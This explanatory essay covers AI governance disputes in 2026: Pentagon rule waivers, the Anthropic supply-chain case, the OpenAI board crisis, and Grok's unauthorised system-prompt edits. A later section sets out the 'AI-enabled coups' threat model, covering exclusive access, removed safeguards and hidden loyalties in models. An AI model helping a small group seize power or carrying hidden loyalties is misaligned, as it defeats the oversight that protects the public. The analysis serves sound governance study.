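The department must also be able to deploy a new model within 30 days of its public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when buying models. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language prevents a supplier from forbidding any use that the law allows.

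### One waiver from request to fielding

Suppose the leader of an Agent Network project has software that reroutes supply convoys when the enemy attacks a road. A departmental rule requires 90 days of testing with false and missing reports before the software can run on a classified network. Testing can start on 1 May and would end on 30 July, but her demonstration is due by 9 July.

She tells Michael and the deputy secretary in her April report that the rule will make her late. The board's lawyers find that the department wrote the rule, so the board can change it, which it could not do if Congress had enacted it. In early May the board cuts the testing to 15 days.

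The testing office may object, or it may not hear of the request until afterwards. Hegseth did not specify who sits on the board, whether it must consult the office that wrote a rule, whether a waiver expires, or whether anyone must record the reasons for it.

The software passes its short test, and security officials authorise it on one network. Hegseth wants other networks to accept such authorisations without repeating the checks, so the software spreads quickly and is running in 20 headquarters by September. Hegseth also wants the department to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission. The new software does well on usage, and the older planning tool loses its funding.

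In December an exercise shows that a few false attack reports can make the software send every convoy down the same road. The full test might have caught this. Withdrawing the waiver would take one signature, but it would not bring the old tool back. In June, a single headquarters could have returned to the old tool within a week. By December the old contract has ended and the planners who knew the tool have moved on, so going back would take four months. A commander who thinks the waiver was a mistake may still prefer to keep the software and wait for a repair.

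The waiver is therefore much easier to undo than its consequences, and the same is true of several other parts of the strategy:

| Instruction | How a later secretary could end it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Single leaders and monthly reports | Issue a new memorandum | Very little |
| Seven days to justify refusing data | Issue a new memorandum | Data already copied, and models trained on it |
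| Waivers by the board | Restore the rules | Software already in use, and units that rely on it |
| "Any lawful use" terms | Change the standard clause | Contracts already signed |
| Funding that follows use | Change the criteria | Older systems that have already closed |

Another instruction works against lock-in. Hegseth told programme managers to insist on modular designs, with documented connections that let another company replace a component without the original contractor's help. If the convoy software had such connections, a rival could replace it in weeks. But the modular rule is a departmental requirement, so under the memorandum's wording the board could waive it for an urgent project.

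### The case for speed and the case for controls

According to Lopez's official report, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" in the speech announcing the strategy and said the department would now treat slow testing, contracting and security approval as operational risks. This argument has some merit, because a soldier can die when a useful system is stuck in review, and the reviewers rarely get the blame.

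Sankar (2026), in *The Last Supper Is Over*, makes the case more fully. He writes that officials took 18 months after ChatGPT's public release in late 2022 to approve OpenAI's models even for unclassified work. Each AI company also had its own rules on military use. He blames thousands of little-known rules that the department imposed on itself, and he likes the board because it can remove obstacles instead of studying them. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the department, so he stands to gain from faster buying. His point about the rules still has force, because Congress did not write them and a secretary who is accountable for the department can reasonably repeal what earlier secretaries imposed.

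A repeal removes a rule for everyone, and people who depend on the rule can notice that it has gone. A waiver is harder to notice because the rule stays on the books, and an outsider who reads it may believe that every system passed a 90-day test.

For *Professor*, Kirkland (2026) interviewed Jessica Tillipman of The George Washington University's law school, the leading academic critic of the memorandum. Tillipman pointed out that Hegseth named no compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace the ones the board removes. In the convoy example, the board could have limited the software to one headquarters until it passed the full test, or made the waiver expire after 60 days. The board can add such conditions but does not have to.

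She also thinks "any lawful use" changes how the government bargains. When broad use is the standard term, officials must justify adding oversight, such as rights to audit a supplier, obtain data and demand tests. Officials must also favour models that score well on "objectivity", which Hegseth did not define, and she expects losing bidders to challenge contracts over it.

The dispute is partly about staffing. A skilled contracting officer with enough time can decide case by case which checks a project needs. But the department has been losing such people through retirements, buyouts and layoffs, so fewer officials are making more of these decisions, under more pressure to say yes. Defense One (2026) also noted that the strategy never mentions the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. The principles may still apply, but Hegseth told the chief digital and AI officer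 to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new memorandum.

The law still limits the board. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's framework for the department's programme managers, presents the memorandum alongside binding requirements in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The board cannot waive those requirements, and it cannot abolish the independent weapons tester or the inspector general, whose offices were created by statute.

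It is unclear which rules, if any, the board has waived. Hegseth did not tell it to publish its waivers or send them to Congress, and public commentary describes its power without naming a rule that it has suspended. Congress has had opportunities to ask. On 14 May Michael appeared before a House subcommittee, whose chairman wanted to know how the reorganisation was going "four months in", according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. A subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard him five days later. But members can hardly ask for the reasons behind a waiver they have never heard of.

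### The dispute with Anthropic

The question of "any lawful use" soon led to a public quarrel. Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and began reviewing contracts from the Biden years. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that he later told an audience of technology companies he was alarmed to find dozens of restrictions, including one against planning operations that might lead to explosions. He feared that a model could stop working in the middle of a mission. He did not name the supplier. Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available on the department's classified systems at the time.

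Michael had inherited a form of lock-in, because his predecessors had accepted one supplier on terms he disliked and the armed forces had come to depend on it. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, because Claude was so deeply embedded in classified systems, including some used in the war with Iran.

Michael and Anthropic describe the disagreement differently. In WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), Michael gives the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He says a human operator might not be able to identify it in time, so he wants AI that can act by itself. Anthropic said it had sought to rule out only mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It accepted that the department makes military decisions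 and denied ever objecting to a particular operation.

Michael said the department would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". This is a version of the right to be wrong, and it is persuasive about who should decide how the armed forces fight. But a supplier, unlike a subordinate officer, can decline to sell something, and the government can buy it elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the department had accepted similar restrictions. If so, the dispute may not have been only about the restrictions.

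The department ended its business with Anthropic, and Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, which affects its work with other military contractors. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this unprecedented for an American company. Hegseth announced the designation publicly four days before he formally made the determination on 3 March. Seventeen former national security officials later argued in a court filing that the conclusion came before the reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Several of them had served Democratic presidents, so the administration could call them partisan, but the order of events is not in dispute. After the announcement, an official who reviewed the evidence and reached a different conclusion would have had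 to contradict the secretary in public.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under a law on defence contracts. She found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process before the penalty, according to CNN's account of the ruling, quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Officials then gave different signals. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", and that Michael later said the company was still designated.

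On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. He did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. He had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that the company had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law, like the other one, required malicious intent.

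Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical of the evidence. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most suppliers of AI models could do the same, so the ruling gives a future secretary considerable discretion on this point.

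In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The case shows more accountability than the convoy waiver would. Hegseth had to give reasons, judges read them, and one judge dissented in public. But the first final ruling took nearly six months, and by then the department had told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products. A contractor that has rebuilt its software around another model has little reason to switch back, whoever wins.

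### The telephone call and the executive order

While the two lawsuits were under way, the White House was preparing an executive order on how the government should examine powerful AI models before their release. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), on Wednesday 20 May officials invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The White House called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying there.

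David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. One official said that nobody else knew about the call and that it "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and help China. Press reports said that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called, but Musk and Meta disputed the reported timing, which matters because a call made after the cancellation could not have caused it.

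Sacks's call may not have been decisive either, because Trump may already have disliked the order and needed only a reminder. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Another source said the president hates regulation.

Sacks did nothing unlawful, and he was lobbying the president rather than disobeying him. The problem was that the officials who had drafted the order had no chance to answer him before Trump cancelled the ceremony. They had anticipated his main objection by stating in the draft that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A staff secretary of the kind Jerry Jones described would have shown the president this passage alongside Sacks's complaint. Sacks was also a private citizen by then, so he did not have to defend his advice before Congress.

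The cancellation was easy to reverse, however, because the draft still existed and still had supporters, reportedly including Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, which was much stricter than the draft. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version of the order that allowed 30 days for review before a model's release, down from 90 in the draft.

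The direct calls therefore seem to have changed the text without settling the matter. Even that change might have come about in another way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had publicly pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would give the government's testers about six models to examine at once. A 30-day review would give them about two, with a third of the time to find faults in each. It was unclear whether the testers could have handled six.

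Frazier and Rozenshtein worry most that there is no reliable procedure for settling such disagreements. The same president can take another call next month, and they conclude that a stable policy would have to come from Congress.

### Early access to models

Earlier in 2026, before the order, the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading AI companies that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The order was meant to build on these agreements.

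Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, would lead the classified testing that set the threshold. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government and some "trusted partners" access before the public release. They would look for weaknesses that the model could exploit in important software, so that the software's owners could fix them first. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury would coordinate the repairs.

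A direct route makes sense here because publishing a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers, and a bank or power company that hears early can protect itself. But when the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly to rival companies. Officials who help choose the trusted partners also help decide which companies can defend themselves first. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept these drawbacks because the likely alternative is access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case.

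It is hard to follow from outside how access has worked since June. Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that two weeks after Trump signed the order, more than 30 people from industry and universities called on the administration to free an Anthropic model. They argued that the United States had to keep up with foreign competitors and defenders needed to repair their networks. The signatories evidently believed that officials could hold a model back, regardless of what the draft had promised about licensing. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

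Officials can also put pressure on AI companies that don't cooperate. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael said in an interview the government would use export controls and other executive powers against them. Export controls are lawful, and an official may reasonably want leverage over companies whose products could help attackers. But a company that has watched the department exclude Anthropic from its supply chain will probably hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. If officials and companies settle the real terms of access in such conversations, Congress can learn only part of what companies have agreed to by reading the order.

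### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body that could make the president's AI advice more orderly. Five days earlier he had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The announcement followed a voluntary safety accord that he and several technology companies had signed at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to it.

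The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its first task, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), is to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government within 120 days. It will also look at how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches, and at what the government could do better with its existing powers. The 120 days, counted from the announcement, end on 1 February 2027, so the report was not yet due in December 2026.

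An official body has advantages over a telephone call from a former adviser. It is publicly known, it has named members and a deadline, and several of its members must answer to Congress because of the posts they hold. Trump also wants it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's staff could give the president a written record of who disagreed and why, which he lacked on the morning of 21 May.

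It also has weaknesses. As chief of staff, Wiles can decide which of its disputes reach the president, and her post does not require Senate confirmation. Michael helps advise on the risks of AI while his office runs the board that waives rules for military AI. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to what Hegseth wrote in January. Several members may turn out to be cautious, but anyone who wants to slow a project down will have to argue with people who have publicly committed to speed.

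The force has not closed the informal routes either. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Sacks still advises the president on AI, as does Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Either could call the president on the day Clayton delivers his report.

Its influence already extends into law enforcement. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks them to, when they seek to open an AI-related investigation and again before they seek charges. This notice can stop two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same company. It also means that officials in regular contact with a White House group may know about a case before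 the company or the public does. Whether that affects any prosecution will depend partly on what those officials pass on and whether anyone records it.

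## Direct routes and exclusive access inside AI developers

OpenAI's directors had, on paper, more power over their chief executive than most company boards have. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing safe AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. In November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

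Much of the evidence about the days around Altman's dismissal comes from a later lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, executives and former directors testified about the dismissal under oath, some in person and others in recorded depositions. Few of them were disinterested. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had a stake in the company worth about $7 billion and had since founded another AI company. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, runs a rival company.

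### What the board did not hear

Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, recalled that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so OpenAI has grounds to question her motives, but she and Toner agree on this point.

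Altman has a reasonable defence on ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it as a research preview of technology that was mostly available to customers already, and few people at the company expected it to attract millions of users. Other complaints are harder to explain this way. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a secondary summary rather than sworn evidence, reports that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

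Altman was in effect the board's gatekeeper, and directors who doubted him needed to hear from his subordinates without asking his permission.

### The 52-page memo

Sutskever was both a director and the chief scientist. Toner testified that Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns about Altman was a starting point for the dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He then talked with all three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who did not work for OpenAI. They asked him for screenshots to support his claims, and he wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

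When lawyers questioned him in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the memo to the three independent directors in a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, who chaired the board. A record survived because lawyers kept copies of both memos.

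Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. She had first tried the normal route by complaining to Altman himself. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field describes a document dated September 2022 in which Murati wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked Altman to bring concerns about her work directly to her.

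Sutskever checked very little of what Murati gave him. He included an allegation about why Altman had left an earlier job, which Murati had heard from another executive. Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He said that this had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He suggested people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed up. Looking back, he testified that second-hand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

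The directors also talked to Murati, a second senior witness, but on many points Sutskever was repeating what she had told him, so the two accounts were less independent than the directors may have thought. The directors did have some evidence of their own, including what Altman had told them in board meetings and what he had left out.

### Five days in November

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November 2023 and named Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the dismissal the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and her colleagues soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

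OpenAI's other executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would defeat its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more open to the merger than he was, Toner most of all. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly called that part of his testimony false and denied that she had made the call with Anthropic happen.

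Murati had meanwhile switched to supporting Altman. The two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2.30 a.m. Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors were about to replace her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire the whole staff to work under Altman.

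More than 750 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and accept Microsoft's offer. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### A warning or a faction's plan

There is a strong case for treating the memo as a legitimate warning. Employees are entitled to tell their company's directors that they think the chief executive is lying, and these directors had asked for evidence. The memo went to the accountable body, whereas Admiral Katō had used his right of access to bypass one. Altman could have blocked the normal route, since he ran the company and sat on the board. Inspectors general and auditors have direct routes for much the same reason.

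Sutskever's own testimony provides the case against, because it shows that people on both sides were thinking about who would have the votes. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it would fail until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left for other reasons. Six remained, so he needed four votes, the number that he and the three directors who received his memo had between them. He testified that he wanted the directors to know what he had written, but also that he thought they should dismiss Altman. In October 2023, after Toner published an article that Sutskever thought praised Anthropic, he and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at some point he had supported removing her.

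These readings are compatible, because someone who wants to remove a chief executive may also have true and important things to report about him. Whatever Sutskever's motives, the directors could have checked what he told them, starting with the people he had suggested and the executives Murati had quoted.

The directors also dismissed Altman before hearing his side. This was understandable, because a warning would have given him time to rally staff and investors, but he rallied them within a weekend anyway. The directors could have reduced that risk by having an outside lawyer interview a few witnesses first, or by suspending him for a week while he replied. Sutskever thought the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

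The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal for a committee of new directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also criticised the old board for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only the summary, and the new directors owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal, gave testimony under oath that agrees with the finding about procedure.

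At the trial, Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. He said he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the directors and acknowledged a breakdown of trust.

### Why the board's authority did not hold

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But they could not order 750 employees to keep working for his successor. Japan's prime ministers had a similar problem with the army, which could lawfully bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply an army minister.

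Threats to resign are often empty because people need their salaries, but Microsoft's offer of jobs largely removed that obstacle for OpenAI's staff. Many employees also owned OpenAI shares and expected to sell some in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Moving to Microsoft would have put that money in doubt, whereas bringing Altman back would probably save it. The staff may sincerely have admired him, but they had a financial reason to want him back. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly about the dismissal.

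The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had not been candid about, and he called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The employees who signed the letter took sides without having seen the evidence, but the directors could hardly show them the screenshots, because most had come from the woman who was now running the company.

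Murati had supplied much of the material behind the decision, but she pressed the directors for a fuller justification rather than vouching for it herself. Toner criticized her for waiting to see which way the wind would blow, saying she "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that her criticisms concerned management, that she had wanted Altman to stay, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors seem not to have found out in advance whether her complaints meant she wanted him dismissed.

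Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had money, computing power and a direct line to Altman. During the negotiations, Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that a proposed arrangement would not work. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible new directors. They opposed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described their involvement as making suggestions. With billions at stake, Microsoft had good reason to make them, but this meant that the largest investor was helping to choose directors whose duty was to OpenAI's mission.

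A board willing to let the company collapse could have held out, and Toner's reported remark suggests she at least considered it. The directors had this option because OpenAI's structure freed them from any duty to investors. But letting the company collapse would have sent the staff and much of their knowledge to Microsoft, where the directors would have had no authority over them.

### The testimony about the Deployment Safety Board

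OpenAI also had a Deployment Safety Board, an internal committee that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided one new model did not need this review. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. When a lawyer asked during her testimony whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no.

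Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, and the questions at his deposition identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted at the deposition that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the committee. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a more serious claim. He asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The expert replied that no board could accept such conduct, but he had no evidence of his own about the release. Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption if, as seems likely, she was describing the same model. In a separate incident, Microsoft had earlier deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety review, which may have added to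 the confusion. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that deployment among the reasons for Altman's dismissal.

The record therefore shows only that Murati swore Altman had misreported the lawyers' view and that she had the model reviewed. It does not show that GPT-4 Turbo escaped review or settle whether Altman lied, since he might have misunderstood Kwon. Murati discovered the discrepancy by asking one question of the person Altman had cited, and the directors could have checked much of the memo the same way.

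### What the verdict left undecided

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* explains that the law gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk lost because he sued too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. His claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the court was never going to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The events of November 2023 served mainly as evidence of Altman's character. The witnesses testified under oath and lawyers for both sides could challenge their accounts, so their testimony is better evidence than the earlier leaks and podcasts, but no judge or jury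 has ruled on who was telling the truth.

### Grok's unauthorised instructions

Sutskever and Murati had to persuade directors to act, but an engineer who can edit a live product may be able to act alone. This happened twice in 2025 at Musk's company xAI with Grok, its chatbot that answers questions on the social network X.

Both incidents involved Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and users normally do not see. In February, users found an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI removed the instruction.

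At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated matters such as baseball. The company said the change broke its policies and that the person responsible had bypassed its normal review. It did not name the person or give a motive. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

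Prompt changes are among the easiest decisions to reverse, since the company only has to restore the old text. They also take effect immediately and everywhere. If the health ministry's official had had this kind of access, she could have changed every patient's record on Friday without involving the minister.

Users caught both changes partly by luck. The February line was visible to anyone who got Grok to reveal its instructions, and the May answers were absurd. If someone had told Grok to describe one side of a dispute a little more warmly, users might have taken months to notice and longer to prove it. Publishing the prompt helps, provided the published text is the one in use. It helps much less if someone alters the model through training, because the change is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers worry in particular about hidden loyalties, where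 a model has learned to favour some person or group without its other users knowing.

### The argument about exclusive access

The employee at xAI bypassed colleagues who might have objected. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if the leaders of an AI project no longer needed such colleagues. It covers attempts to seize control of a whole state and the steps inside a company or government that might lead to them. One danger it describes is exclusive access, in which a small group can use an AI system's strongest capabilities while others, including overseers, cannot.

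They start from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to obey them, officials have to carry out their orders, and workers have to keep the economy going. Each of these people can refuse, delay or tell somebody. A little arithmetic, which is not in their report, shows how much protection this can give. If a plot needs *n* people, and each independently has a chance *r* of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

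*(1 − r)ⁿ*

Suppose *r* is only 2 per cent. A plot that needs 200 people then has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting past all of them. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. Real conspirators choose people they trust and keep most of them ignorant of the full plan, so a real 200-person plot would have a better chance than this calculation gives, but it would still gain from needing fewer people.

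AI systems could also refuse to help with a coup, but a thousand copies of one model would not provide a thousand independent chances of refusal. All the copies may refuse if the developer has trained the model to do so, and perhaps none will if someone has removed that training. Much of the protection that used to come from having many people involved would then depend on who controls the training.

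Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to be able to help a small group plan strategy, persuade people, break into computer systems and design weapons. They also expect AI to take over much of the work of AI research, which could let the leading project improve its models very quickly and pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then restrict the best models to themselves, citing security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would direct millions of highly capable systems while employees, directors and officials had older ones or none.

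| Step in the argument | What people have already seen | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders need the cooperation of many people | OpenAI's staff forced the return of a chief executive | Leaders will stop needing it |
| AI can replace those people | Models write software and find serious security flaws | Models can replace enough soldiers, officials and staff to take control of a state |
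| One developer gets far ahead | A few companies build the strongest models and use them before their customers can | Automated research gives one company a lead that others cannot close |
| Leaders keep the best models to themselves | Developers have restricted models on security grounds | Leaders also shut out their own staff and overseers |
| The models obey them | Developers can change a model's behaviour through prompts and training | Leaders can remove its safeguards without anyone stopping them |

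The full scenario requires every step to hold, so it is less likely than its least likely step. But some steps make others more likely. A developer whose models can do most of its research needs its researchers less and may find it easier to shut them out.

The OpenAI crisis also shows that replacing staff with AI would not always favour the chief executive. If AI systems had been able to run OpenAI in 2023, directors who controlled those systems could have dismissed Altman and ignored the employees' letter. In practice, a chief executive and a few engineers would probably have the passwords, even though the directors would have a legal right to them.

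#### Competition, armies and leaks

Competition between developers is probably the best reason to doubt the scenario. A company that is only a few months ahead cannot easily overpower a country whose armed forces, intelligence agencies and other AI developers have nearly equal models. Rivals also have a strong motive to look for and publicise anything suspicious. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up research, because a company might make several years' progress in those months. Nobody has shown that progress will speed up so much. Experiments take computing power and time, and rivals with similar models would speed up too.

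Competition can also encourage secrecy. A company that fears a rival has a reason to hide its best model, limit how many employees know about it and hurry its reviews. Several secretive companies may still be safer than one, but their employees and directors would be no better informed.

Critics can also point out that controlling a state takes physical force. Persuasive text and stolen passwords are not enough to arrest legislators or hold a capital city, and armies still consist mainly of people. While this remains true, a coup by a company alone looks unlikely. The argument is less reassuring about a head of government who already commands an army and wants AI to replace the officials most likely to object. It also does not apply to smaller uses of exclusive access that need no soldiers, such as a chief executive using a private model to outmanoeuvre his own board.

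Exclusive access is also hard to keep secret, because hundreds of people work on a large model and some would notice if their leaders cut off their access. This protection depends on employees knowing what normal access looks like and having somewhere to report a change, which whistleblower law can partly provide.

#### The security case for restricted release

A developer may restrict a model so that defenders can repair software before attackers find the flaws, which is also why the White House wanted early testing. But a leader who wanted exclusive access for bad reasons would give the same explanation, so outsiders cannot judge a restriction by the company's stated reason. They can ask who has access, who chose them, and whether any of them can check on the company.

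Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access. They do not recommend releasing everything. A government testing body or a rival company's security team could have access to a model that is not sold to the public.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of these flaws had not yet been fixed, so the security case for restricting the model was strong.

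Anthropic gave large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners were to use the model to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this.

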